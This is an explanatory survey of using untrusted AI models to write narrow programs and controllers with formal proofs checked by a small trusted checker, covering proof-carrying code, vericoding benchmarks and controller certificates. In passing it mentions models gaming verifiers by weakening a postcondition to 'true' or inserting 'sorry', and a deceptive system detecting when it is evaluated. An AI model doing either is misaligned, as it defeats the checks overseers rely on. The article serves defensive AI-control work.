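# Using an untrusted general model to synthesize narrow agents with verifiable guarantees

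## How can a program be trusted when its author is not?

Verified synthesis by an untrusted model is a proposed way of getting useful work out of a capable AI system without relying on its intentions. People ask the system for a small program that does one job, and for evidence, such as a mathematical proof, that the program meets a precise description of that job. A separate, much simpler program then checks the evidence. People use the small program only if the evidence passes, and the AI system that wrote it is not part of the finished product.

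The methods come from formal verification, the branch of computer science that treats programs as mathematical objects and proves theorems about them. They appeal to people who worry about AI because large neural networks are trained rather than designed, so nobody can reliably predict how a network will behave by inspecting it. A short program with a proof is easier to trust. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having powerful networks write formally verified code as an alternative to deploying the networks themselves.

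### The parts of the arrangement

Necula and Lee (1996) addressed this problem without AI in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*. They wanted an operating system to run packet filters written by strangers. A packet filter is a small program that examines each message arriving from the network and decides whether a given application should receive it. It runs fastest inside the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system, where a faulty or malicious program can also do the most damage. Necula and Lee required each filter to come with a proof that it was harmless. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter with no further checks.

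- The generator is the untrusted source of the program and its evidence. For Necula and Lee it was any application programmer. In verified synthesis it is a general AI model.
- The artifact, a, is what the generator hands over for use: a program, a controller, a neural network or a binary. An artifact that senses and acts within one bounded task and interface is a narrow agent. A packet filter is about as narrow as they come, since it takes in one packet and returns yes or no.
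- The specification, S, is a formal statement of what the artifact must and must not do. A packet filter must touch no memory outside the packet and a small scratch area, and it must contain no loops.
- The environment model, M, is the formal description of the machine or physical system in which the guarantee holds. For the filters it was an abstract version of the DEC Alpha processor. For a drone's autopilot it would include equations of flight and a bound on the wind.
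- The certificate, c, is evidence that a checker can test without repeating the search that found it. It may be a proof, or an invariant, which is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves.
- The checker is the program that accepts or rejects an artifact together with its certificate.

A proof is useful only if it proves the right theorem about the program. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) therefore has the recipient work out independently what the proof must establish. The recipient's software goes through the machine code one instruction at a time and builds a logical formula, the verification condition. An instruction that loads data from address r + 8 adds the requirement that the program may read that address. A conditional branch adds the requirements of both paths, each under the condition that the path is taken. A loop needs an invariant, and the formula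 requires that the invariant hold on entry and that each pass around the loop preserve it. The generator computes the same formula and proves it, and the recipient checks that the enclosed proof proves exactly that formula. Finding invariants and proofs can take great effort, but the generator does all of that work. The proof checker is simple, and Necula reports that a naive version took a couple of pages of code.

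### What acceptance guarantees

Write check(a, c, S, M) for the checker's verdict. The central claim of the whole approach is then:

*For every a and every c: if check(a, c, S, M) = accept, then a satisfies S in every behaviour of M.*

A checker with this property is sound. The property holds for every pair of artifact and certificate, regardless of what generated them. This includes any pair that a hostile generator would choose after studying the checker.

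In *Efficient Certified RAT Verification*, Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues (2016) proved a theorem of this form about a working checker. They used Coq (now called Rocq), a proof assistant, which is software for writing formal proofs and checking them with a small core called the kernel. They proved that for every logical formula F and every "oracle" O, if refute(F, O) returns true, then F has no solution. The oracle is whatever supplies the purported proof, and the theorem holds even if the oracle is buggy or malicious.

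Necula concluded that the recipient needs no digital signature, because if somebody tampers with the code or the proof in transit, either validation fails or the altered program is also safe. A signature establishes only who sent a program, and Necula points out that even trusted people make errors and occasionally act maliciously. The same reasoning makes hallucination, in which language models produce confident nonsense, much less of a problem. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, counts proof writing among the best uses of such models, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

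A sound checker guarantees only that any artifact it accepts satisfies S. It may reject a good artifact, and a hostile generator may supply none at all. An accepted artifact may also fail at anything S does not require. Necula and Lee's specification, for example, protected the operating system, but a filter that discarded every packet would have satisfied it.

Even when the generator need not be trusted, other things must be correct for an accepted guarantee to hold. Together they are usually called the trusted computing base. The checker must be sound in practice as well as in theory, and Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found soundness defects in three existing proof checkers. The specification must express what people wanted. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, ranks this as the most important worry left after a proof has succeeded, since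 with wrong definitions "the proofs mean nothing". The environment model must allow for everything the real system can do that affects S. For example, a proof that an autopilot keeps a drone level in winds of up to 10 metres per second does not cover stronger winds. Finally, the program that runs must be identical to the one the checker examined, down to the bit.

In Philipp's own system, AI agents wrote every theory, proof and line of code. A user does not have to trust the agents' code, tests or reports, but does have to trust the core of the proof assistant Isabelle, several compilers, the parsers that read input files, the tools that stop agents from editing specifications, and the specifications themselves.

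### Why checking can be easier than finding

Let x and y each be true or false, write ∨ for "or" and ¬ for "not", and consider four conditions, which logicians call clauses:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

Can any choice of x and y make all four true? Questions of this kind matter because verification tools can translate the question of whether a program ever reaches a forbidden state into a set of clauses, usually with many variables. If the clauses are unsatisfiable, meaning that no assignment of true and false to the variables makes them all true, the program never reaches a forbidden state.

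The direct method is to try every assignment. Two variables give four assignments, and each breaks exactly one clause. Setting both variables false breaks clause 1, setting only y true breaks clause 2, setting only x true breaks clause 3, and setting both true breaks clause 4. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, which for n = 300 is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

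Philipp gives a two-step certificate for the same conclusion. Each step adds a clause and carries a hint that lists earlier clauses to look at in order.

- Step 5 adds the clause x, with the hint 1, 2. Suppose x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true, and clause 2 is false. So x must be true.
- Step 6 adds the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy, with the hint 5, 3, 4. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then forces y to be true, and clause 4 is false.

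The checker follows the hints and confirms at each step that the named clause has only one possibility left, or none at the last step. It never guesses a variable's value or backtracks. If we delete clause 4, setting x and y to true satisfies the remaining clauses, so any certificate of unsatisfiability must be invalid. The checker still gets through clauses 5 and 3, but it finds no false clause at the end and rejects the certificate.

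This format is called LRAT. In the older and more widely supported DRAT format, a certificate lists the new clauses without the hints, so the checker has to search for the clauses that force each value. Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note that a single step may involve thousands of forced values. They had a fast, unverified program do this search and write down the hints. Nobody has to trust that program either, because a bad hint can only make the checker reject the proof. The program might even turn a faulty proof into a correct one. The remaining work was simple enough that they built two checkers and proved both correct, one in Coq and one in the theorem prover ACL2.

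The work of checking grows with the length of the certificate, not with the number of assignments. This saves a lot of work when the certificate is short, but the LRAT proofs in Philipp's tests ran to 4.6 gigabytes, and nobody knows a proof format that guarantees a short certificate for every unsatisfiable formula. Checking is much easier for a satisfiable formula, because the satisfying assignment is itself the certificate. The untrusted generator must still do the search, so the method works for problems where the generator can find evidence of manageable size.

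### Guarantees about artifacts and guarantees about actions

A proof about a packet filter covers every packet the filter will receive, but a weaker kind of guarantee covers only one answer at a time. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that return, with each output, a witness that the output is correct. Its first example is testing whether a network of points and links is bipartite, meaning that the points can be painted in two colours so that every link joins different colours. An ordinary program answers only yes or no, and the user has to trust it. A certifying program also returns the colouring if the answer is yes, or, if it is no, a closed loop with an odd number of links, around which two colours cannot alternate. Either witness is quick to check, and the user need not know why one of the two always exists. The program may still be wrong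 about the next network, so the user has to check every answer.

Let a(x) be the artifact's output on input x. A guarantee about the artifact means that S(x, a(x)) holds for every x that M allows, while a guarantee about an output means that S(x, y) holds for one particular input x and output y.

Several proposals from 2026 apply the one-at-a-time version to the actions of AI agents. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent. The agent may spend at most 2,000 euros, including fees, and every hotel must have a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The agent runs inside a sealed environment, the Airlock, and must attach a proof to each booking or payment. The Airlock itself forms the statement to be proved. When the agent tries to book an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission, the statement is false, so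 no proof exists and the booking does not happen. This check does not depend on the agent's motives. But the untrusted agent still carries out the whole task, and it decides whatever the contract leaves open.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, turns such a condition into arithmetic, so that a short cryptographic proof can attest to it. Zero stands for true and any positive number for false. An equation s = t becomes (s − t)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Take the rule that a payment p must equal the invoice q and go to account A or account B. If k is the account the agent chose, the rule becomes

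(p − q)² + (k − A)² (k − B)² = 0.

Neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if both terms are zero. The recipient can check the cryptographic proof without repeating the agent's computation and, in some versions, without seeing its private data.

Some researchers think that checking a program's actions is the only safe choice when its generator may be hostile. In *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects*, Hu, Goel and Bindschaedler (2026) consider an AI model that rewrites device drivers, the programs that operate disks and other hardware, for each machine. Suppose the operating system asks for a write to disk block 100 and the driver issues a write to block 200. The command is legal, but it permanently destroys data. Hu and colleagues would let the driver only propose commands, while a fixed mediator compares each command with the original request and refuses it if they don't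 match. They object to relying on proofs about the driver because the hardware model is never complete, compilers are rarely verified, and nothing signals when a proof's assumptions fail. Each rewritten driver would also need a new proof.

These objections are fair when a proof is badly founded. Hu and colleagues grant that a system verified down to a trusted model of the machine needs no mediator, and they do not claim that their own trusted base is smaller. Like a proof, the mediator needs a correct specification, and it must also control every route by which the driver could act. Their paper is a position paper, with no implementation or measurements.

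A proof about a whole artifact has two advantages over a gate. The first is speed. A controller that adjusts a motor a thousand times a second has little time for a new proof at each adjustment. Necula's filters, by contrast, ran about ten times faster than equivalents in an interpreted language that checked every memory access at run time. The second is that the proof can establish that something *will* happen, for example that the program always answers. Hu and colleagues exclude such guarantees because a driver may propose nothing.

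### Proofs and tests

Testing a program on some of its inputs works tolerably well against accidental errors, which tend to show up on many inputs, but badly against an author who chooses where to put the fault. If a program misbehaves on a single 64-bit input, a million random tests have about a 5 in 100 trillion chance of hitting it. A proof covers every input, including that one, because it is based on the program's text instead of a sample of its behaviour.

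In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) apply the same criticism to the testing of AI models themselves. OpenAI and its testers evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. Any conclusion from tests also assumes that the conditions of use resemble those of the test, and a deceptive system could exploit that assumption by detecting when it is being evaluated.

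Testing does have one advantage over proof, because it runs the real system, while a proof concerns only M. If M leaves out the fact that a sensor freezes in cold weather, no amount of checking will reveal it, but a track test in winter might.

### From theorem provers to guaranteed safe AI

The division between an untrusted search and a small trusted core goes back to the British computer scientist Robin Milner. In 1972 Milner built a proof checker at Stanford called LCF, for Logic for Computable Functions. Gordon recounts in *From LCF to HOL* that it stored whole proofs and kept running short of memory. For its successor at Edinburgh, Milner decided to store only the theorems. The system gave theorems their own data type, and only the axioms and rules of inference could produce values of that type. Users could write proof-search programs as elaborate or careless as they liked, and the programming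 language's type checker ensured that any theorem the programs produced was valid.

The drawback was that Edinburgh LCF produced no certificate for others to examine, so a sceptic had to trust the core of the system. In the alternative, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, the system stores the full low-level proof so that an independent program can check it. Paulson notes that somebody who absolutely distrusts the supplied proof can write that program. This alternative is the more natural model for an untrusted AI generator. Necula's proof-carrying code applied it to machine code.

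Certifying algorithms have a longer and more scattered history. McConnell and colleagues trace the idea to al-Khwarizmi, whose book on algebra described a partial check on multiplication. Its modern advocates, Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, came to it after finding a bug in LEDA, their library of algorithms. The bug was in a program that tests whether a network can be drawn flat without its links crossing, and it led them to conclude that library programs ought to justify their answers.

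Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, applied the approach to controlling advanced AI and argued that proof is the only path to guaranteed safety. Dalrymple and colleagues then set out a general framework with three components. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies an auditable guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the model. These correspond to M, S and the checker. The framework does not depend on how the AI system was made. It is looser than the soundness formula in one respect, since its guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that improves with more computation.

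That looseness is partly a response to doubts about M. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With an error rate of one in ten thousand, that bound falls to about 37 per cent after ten thousand steps, so a strong guarantee for a long-running system requires a very accurate model.

The framework's ambitions extend to general-purpose AI, for which the specification might have to define "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale from level 0, none, to level 7, a complete encoding of everything people might want in every context. Hand-written rules for limited properties sit at level 3. Writing such rules is already routine in the design of automatic controllers, they observe, and it gets harder as a system's setting becomes more open-ended. This is the main argument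 for asking the generator for *narrow* agents. (Dalrymple's employer at the time, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has funded a programme along these lines.)

A more recent proposal, proof-carrying output, again concerns single outputs. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) present it in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide* as an extension of proof-carrying code from fixed programs to the answers of AI systems. A named authority, such as a tax office, publishes a rule φ that a computer can decide. The AI system receives an input x and returns an answer y with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1. Before acting on the answer, the recipient checks the proof and records a cryptographic commitment to the query, answer, proof and checker version in an immutable ledger, so that nobody can later deny what they relied on. Avni and colleagues built working examples for tax computation, autonomous vehicles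 and the transparency of recommendations. Their proposal does not cover free-form prose, whether the inputs are authentic, or whether φ is the right rule.

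## How does a model write a program together with its proof?

A language model rarely gets both a program and its proof right on the first attempt, so it works in a loop with a verifier, which rejects faulty drafts and reports their errors. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) used a simple version of this loop, outlined below, on thousands of small programming tasks.

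1. Someone fixes the specification. For a single function it usually consists of a precondition, which states what the function may assume about its inputs, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of its output. The model may not edit either one. Otherwise it could replace the postcondition with "true" and prove that.
2. The model proposes code and annotations. It receives a file with holes in it and returns text for each hole. The annotations include loop invariants and lemmas, which are small auxiliary theorems that the main proof uses.
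3. The verifier derives the verification conditions from the code and the specification, much as Necula's software did for machine code.
4. A prover checks the conditions. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, both hand them to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic and other theories can be satisfied. To check that A implies B, the verifier asks the solver whether A and not-B can hold together. If they cannot, the condition is true. In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq, the model writes the proof itself, with help from automated tactics, and the kernel checks it.
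5. The verifier returns the failures. A failure may come with an error message, a counterexample, or only a notice that the solver ran out of time.
6. The model repairs the code, the annotations or both, and the process goes back to step 3.

Bursuc and colleagues gave each model five attempts per task, or ten on the hardest set. A script searched every draft for known ways of switching off the checker, such as "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

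### A program that adds numbers

Suppose the task is to add the whole numbers from 0 to n − 1. The precondition is n ≥ 0 and the postcondition is s = n(n − 1)/2. A model might propose this program:

```
s := 0
i := 0
while i < n:
    s := s + i
    i := i + 1
```

For n = 4, s starts at 0 and then takes the values 0, 1, 3 and 6. The model must also supply an invariant, such as s = i(i − 1)/2 and 0 ≤ i ≤ n, from which the verifier derives three conditions.

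- Start: the invariant must hold before the first pass. With s = 0 and i = 0 it becomes 0 = 0 and 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, which is true because n ≥ 0.
- Step: if the invariant holds and i < n, it must hold again after one pass. The new sum is i(i − 1)/2 + i = (i + 1)i/2, which is the same formula with i + 1 in place of i. Since i < n and both are whole numbers, i + 1 ≤ n.
- Exit: when the loop stops, the invariant must imply the postcondition. The loop stops when i ≥ n, and the invariant gives i ≤ n, so i = n and s = n(n − 1)/2.

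These conditions show that the answer is right if the loop stops. The loop does stop, because n − i is never negative inside it and falls by one on each pass.

Suppose the model leaves out 0 ≤ i ≤ n and writes only s = i(i − 1)/2 as the invariant. The start and step conditions still hold, but the exit condition fails. A solver might return the counterexample n = 2, i = 3, s = 3, in which the invariant holds and the loop has stopped, but the answer should be 1. The program never reaches that state. The code is correct but the invariant is too weak, so the model should strengthen it.

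If the model had written i ≤ n instead of i < n in the first line of the loop, the step condition would fail at n = 2, i = 2, s = 1, because the next value of i is 3. The program does reach this state, and then returns 3 instead of 1. Since the verifier is sound, no change to the annotations can make this program pass, and the model has to find the fault in the code. The model can't determine from a failed condition alone whether to change the annotations or the code.

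### The same program with 32-bit integers

The proof above assumes that integers have no largest value, but an unsigned 32-bit integer can be at most 2^32 − 1, or 4,294,967,295. The sum is 4,294,930,221 for n = 92,682, but exceeds this limit for n = 92,683, where it is 4,295,022,903. On a machine where numbers wrap round to zero after the largest value, the program returns 55,607 for n = 92,683.

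A proof about the 32-bit program therefore needs a stronger precondition, n ≤ 92,682, and a further condition for each addition. Before the program adds i to s, the verifier must establish that s + i ≤ 2^32 − 1. The invariant gives s + i = i(i + 1)/2. Since i ≤ n − 1, this is at most n(n − 1)/2, which the precondition keeps within the limit. A person can check this easily, but it involves a product of variables, and no algorithm can decide every statement about products of integers. SMT solvers rely on heuristics for such statements and sometimes time out.

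The specification has to keep using ideal integers. If it computed n(n − 1)/2 in 32-bit arithmetic, the product n(n − 1) would overflow at n = 65,537, before the sum itself does. A model could introduce the same overflow into the program by replacing the loop with the formula, which looks like an improvement.

Tests can miss a fault for years. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues give an example in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*. The binary search in Java's standard library added two array positions to find their midpoint, and the sum could overflow. The fault went unnoticed for nearly a decade because no test used a large enough array.

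### Counterexample-guided synthesis

The loop has an ancestor that used no language model. In the mid-2000s Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, for a language called Sketch. The programmer wrote a program with holes in it, and the tool looked for values h that made the program P_h correct on every input x:

*There is an h such that, for every x, S(x, P_h(x)) holds.*

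Searching for one h that works on infinitely many inputs is hard, so CEGIS splits the work between a synthesizer and a verifier. The synthesizer finds an h that works on a short list of inputs. The verifier looks for an input on which that h fails and adds it to the list.

Suppose we do not know the formula for the sum above and guess that it has the form an² + bn. The list starts with n = 0, where the sum is 0. Any a and b fit this, and the synthesizer picks a = b = 0. The verifier finds that n = 2 should give 1, so the synthesizer now needs 4a + 2b = 1 and picks a = 0, b = 1/2. The verifier then finds that n = 1 should give 0, which adds the requirement a + b = 0. Only a = 1/2 and b = −1/2 satisfy both equations, which gives n(n − 1)/2. The three conditions of the previous example prove that no counterexample is left.

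In CEGIS every new candidate must fit all the earlier counterexamples, so the search never repeats a failed candidate and is certain to end if the number of candidates is finite. A language model's new candidate may still fail on earlier counterexamples. But CEGIS can only fill in a template that somebody has written, whereas a model can change the algorithm or invent a lemma.

Recent systems run many such loops at once. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026), an agent can hand parts of a proof to sub-agents, which can delegate in turn. Each sub-agent starts with an empty conversation history and returns a finished lemma, a counterexample or partial findings, so its failed attempts stay out of the parent's context. The hardest proofs took more than 300 sub-agents. The system can also prove that the target statement is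 false, which is useful when the code or the specification is wrong.

### Finished code or a proof assistant

There are two main ways to get a verified program in an ordinary language such as Rust or C++. One is to write the program in that language and then prove properties of it. The other is to write the program as mathematical functions in a proof assistant, prove them correct there, and have a tool translate them into the ordinary language, a step called extraction.

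When code is proved after it is written, the proof has to deal with every detail of the implementation. Ganguly and colleagues used a tool called Aeneas to translate Rust programs into Lean. One 67-line program sorts the numbers at even positions in ascending order and those at odd positions in descending order. It became 281 lines of Lean with six loops, and the proof added 307 more. The agent proved only that the program finishes and returns a list as long as its input, not that the output is sorted. Even so, it had to show that no array access in any loop could fall outside the array.

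Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, tried extraction on a larger program, an interpreter that imitates a RISC-V processor one instruction at a time. They gave an AI agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, the manual's description of 47 instructions and did not intervene again. The agent first planned to write and prove the calculations in Rocq and to write the input and output directly in C++. For each instruction, it then wrote a function, stated its properties and proved them. For example, one instruction jumps to a calculated address and saves the return address in a register. Its properties specify both addresses and require memory and all other registers to stay unchanged.

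When Rocq rejected a proof, the agent received the goal that remained open. If several repairs failed, it was instructed to check the theorem and the function against the original requirement before trying again. The agent finished within 30 minutes and produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, about half of them properties and proofs. Extraction produced 2,848 lines of C++, to which the agent added 88 lines. The interpreter passed 265 tests and then ran on 98.2 million automatically generated inputs over 12 hours without crashing or hanging.

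This is impressive for half an hour's work, but the agent wrote the specifications itself and nobody reviewed them. The proofs therefore show only that the interpreter matches the agent's reading of the manual. The tests do little to check that reading, since a language model wrote them too. The 12-hour run looked for crashes and hangs, not wrong answers. Fang and Xiong also assume that the extraction tool is correct.

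Fang and Xiong gave the agent the same task and the same 30 minutes with Dafny, and it failed to finish. The solver kept timing out without indicating why, and the agent tried one variation after another. Fang and Xiong conclude that explicit proofs suit AI agents better than automatic solvers do. One run of each is weak evidence, and the early results on small tasks favored automatic solvers.

An agent that writes its own code can choose code that is easy to prove correct. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vero*, using 43 software projects they had rewritten in Lean. One version of each task supplied the code and asked only for proofs, and the other asked for both. In five cases an agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one that met the same specifications, and proved all 250 specifications across those cases, compared with 201 for the supplied code. But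 writing the code themselves did not help agents overall. Of 172 pairings of agent and project, agents completed 13 only when they wrote the code and 17 only when the code was supplied. When agents got stuck on a proof, they rarely went back to change the code.

### The 2025 vericoding scores

Bursuc and colleagues published the first large set of results in September 2025. They collected 12,504 specifications, discarded some for poor quality, and gave the rest to nine models. The last column of the table covers Verina, a set of 189 small Lean tasks. Bursuc and colleagues also translated most of these tasks into the other two languages.

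| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models | The same, on Verina tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% | 87.3% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% | 46.8% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% | 25.4% |

The figures in the third column, which people usually quote, are for nine models used together. No single model did as well. The tasks also differed between languages, though the Verina column suggests this was not the main reason for the gap.

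Bursuc and colleagues offer several explanations. Dafny's integers are unbounded, while Verus uses Rust's machine integers and must prove that they do not overflow. Language models had been trained on Lean mainly for mathematics. A person writing a Lean proof sees the unfinished goal after every step, but the models received it only five times per task.

Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 per cent were poor translations. Those programs met their specifications, but the specifications required less than the original task did, or something different.

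### Passing tests and passing proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues measured how often a model can prove code that already passes its tests. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 each wrote a program for every Verina specification. If a program passed its tests, the model had up to 50 attempts to prove it correct and then up to 50 to prove it wrong.

On a set of 189 tasks, Opus 4.6 wrote 142 programs that passed but proved only 29 of them correct, or 15.3 per cent of the tasks. GPT-5.1 wrote 136 that passed and proved 35 correct, or 18.5 per cent. Neither model proved any of the remaining programs wrong. On VeriBench, a harder set of 153 tasks, each model proved one program correct.

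The unproved programs may well be correct, and Amrollahi and colleagues describe the difference as a gap in evidence, not a rate of error. They argue that benchmarks should demand proofs because tests no longer separate the best models. To show that the difference matters in practice, they took six bugs from well-known Python projects and wrote formal specifications that distinguished the faulty code from the repaired version, which the projects' own tests had not done.

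The two models could see Lean's error messages but had no tools for searching its library or looking inside an unfinished proof. By October 2026 Ganguly and colleagues had closed the gap, settling all 189 Verina tasks with Claude Fable 5 and their system of sub-agents. This test was easier than writing program and proof together, because the code was supplied and a few tasks may have been settled by showing that their statements were false. Still, the result suggests that most of the earlier failures came from weak proof search.

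### Larger programs

A Verina task is a single function. Real software consists of many functions that depend on one another, and proofs about it have the same structure.

In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested agents on 100 proof tasks from 11 existing Lean projects, including compilers and type systems. In each task, the program and theorem were already written, and the agent had to fill in one missing proof. Ordinary coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI completed between 93 and 100 of the tasks without special tools. With Lwin's framework, which adds a search tool and a second agent that reviews each proof, they completed all 100. The cheapest complete run cost $62. Some of the projects contain unproved lemmas, and a proof that relies on one can still count as a success. Under a stricter rule that rejects such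 proofs and any that depend on running compiled code, the best score was 96.

Ye and colleagues set the harder task of completing whole projects. Their 43 projects contain 743 functions to write and 2,705 specifications to prove. The strongest agent they tested, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 projects in the 90 minutes allowed. (OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since.)

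The agents' failures are clustered. If they were independent, an agent with a 12.7 per cent chance of failing each specification would complete a project of average size, about 63 specifications, roughly once in 5,000 attempts. Ye and colleagues found that the specifications left unproved in a project tend to depend on the same few missing invariants, so an agent that finds those invariants can prove many at once. In the completed projects, lemmas the agents wrote themselves made up nearly three-quarters of the proof text, and almost all of those projects reused at least one lemma for several specifications.

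Machine arithmetic and other details of real code make even short programs harder to verify. Ganguly and colleagues generated new tasks from 2,045 Rust solutions to programming puzzles, translated into Lean with their fixed-width integers, array bounds and loops intact. Given 30 minutes per statement, the system that had settled every Verina task proved 52.7 per cent of a sample of 2,000. It proved 84.1 per cent of the statements about special cases but 31.0 per cent of the full contracts. One statement it failed to prove required only that a 66-line sorting program finish without an error. Some of the other unproved statements may be false, since a model wrote them and only random testing had screened them.

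These scores don't measure speed. According to *P³* (2026), a paper on planning a program and its proof together, Verina sets no limit on running time, so an agent can sometimes satisfy a specification with an exponential-time algorithm that would count as a success but be useless in practice.

### Writing the specification

In all of these benchmarks, the agent received the specification, or at least did not have to show that it matched anyone's intention. In *CLEVER*, a set of 161 problems in Lean, the model must write a formal specification from an English description, without seeing the human-written reference specification. It must then prove the two specifications equivalent, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original tests, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems.

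In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tried CLEVER again with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.6. They allowed an hour per attempt instead of ten minutes, and the agent completed 59 problems by CLEVER's own scoring.

Much of the remaining difficulty came from the benchmark itself. Sosso and colleagues judged 80 of the reference specifications to be wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted their findings. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". For example, if the rule "if the list is not empty, return its largest element" is written this way, it also requires the list not to be empty, which no program can satisfy when given an empty list. Another 13 reference specifications were sound but relied on a different reasonable reading of the English from Claude's.

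Sosso and colleagues also had the agent prove its programs against its own specifications. They set aside four problems that were impossible as written, two of which depended on unproved conjectures. The agent proved 154 of the other 157 programs correct, or 98.1 per cent, which is the end-to-end figure in the first version of their paper. In the revised version, the specification must also be a valid reading of the English, and the count falls to 151, or 96.2 per cent. A machine checks the proofs, but the researchers judged whether the specifications were valid by reviewing Claude's own analysis. This is the main reason the same agent can score 59 or 151 on the same benchmark.

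Specifications are easier to obtain when a trusted program already exists. In Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, AI models translated all 1,276 statements of a textbook, *Logical Foundations*, from Rocq into Lean. For each statement, a program read the Rocq source and generated the specification, a theorem that the translation is equivalent to the original. The model wrote the Lean version, a tool converted it back into Rocq, and the model proved the two Rocq versions equivalent. People had to review the specification generator only once and didn't have to write a specification for each statement.

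Theorem Labs counted two statements as equivalent only if there was a reversible mapping between them and their parts also corresponded. Mathematicians often require only the reversible mapping, but by that standard any two true statements are equivalent. "True" would then be an acceptable translation of "my C++ compiler is correct", provided the compiler is correct.

The models translated 97 per cent of the statements without help. Six very difficult statements blocked the rest, and after people had spent about 15 hours solving those, the models translated the remainder. They succeeded only because they could translate one statement at a time and rely on translations that had already passed the check. No model ever managed to translate a statement together with more than nine others it depended on. The proofs of equivalence came to about 215,000 lines, for 6,000 lines of original statements.

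Theorem Labs estimates that the same work would have taken people 2.75 years. But a textbook is much tidier than most software. The method also works only for tasks such as translation and optimization, where the new program should behave exactly like the old one. If the old program has a bug, the new one will have it too, because the proof shows only that the two are equivalent.

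## How are controllers synthesized and certified?

A controller is a rule that repeatedly turns observations into actions, and its actions affect what it observes next. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the next reading. Most of the programs in the previous section return an answer and stop, but a controller keeps running. Disturbances, such as someone opening a window, also affect the system it controls. The environment model defines which disturbances can occur, and a guarantee about the controller has to hold for every sequence of disturbances the model allows.

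### A controller for one variable

Suppose x measures how far a machine is from its intended position, and changes at each step according to

x' = 1.2x + u + w.

Here x' is the next value, u is the controller's action and w is a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1. The machine can start anywhere in the range |x| ≤ 1 and must never leave it. Without a controller, a machine at x = 0.9 could be at 1.08 one step later.

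A generator proposes the controller u = −0.7x, with the range |x| ≤ 1 as the invariant. Substituting for u gives x' = 0.5x + w. If |x| ≤ 1, then |x'| ≤ 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, so a machine inside the range is still inside it after one step, and therefore after every later step. This calculation covers every starting point in the range and every sequence of allowed disturbances.

Now suppose the generator adds an exception that makes the controller output u = +0.5 when x is between 0.90 and 0.91. At x = 0.905 with no disturbance, the next value is 1.086 + 0.5 = 1.586, which is outside the range. An SMT solver can find this fault by checking whether any x and w satisfy |x| ≤ 1, |w| ≤ 0.1 and |x'| > 1. It returns a counterexample such as this one for the faulty controller and reports that none exist for the original.

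Random testing is much less reliable. The bad interval is 0.01 wide and the whole range is 2 wide, so a uniformly random starting point has a 0.5 per cent chance of landing in the interval. The chance that 100 one-step tests all miss it is 0.995^100, or about 61 per cent. Longer tests don't help, because after one normal step the machine is within 0.6 of zero and never returns to 0.90.

The verdict also depends on where the machine can start. If it always starts with |x| ≤ 0.6, even the faulty controller is safe, and that range is a valid invariant.

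### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

The invariant was easy to guess for one variable. When several variables affect one another, engineers usually describe the invariant with a function of the state. Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2025), in *BarrierBench*, define a barrier certificate as a function B that meets three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
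- If the state changes continuously, with dx/dt = f(x), then B must be falling wherever it equals zero: ∇B(x)·f(x) < 0. If the state changes in steps, with x' = f(x), then B must never rise: B(f(x)) ≤ B(x).

The system starts where B is zero or negative and can't cross to where B is positive, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

The condition for systems that move in steps is stricter than necessary. In the one-variable example, B(x) = |x| − 1 describes the safe range exactly. But if x = 0 and w = 0.1, B rises from −1 to −0.9, which violates the condition even though the state is still well inside the safe range. The function max(|x| − 1, 0) satisfies the condition because it is zero throughout the safe range.

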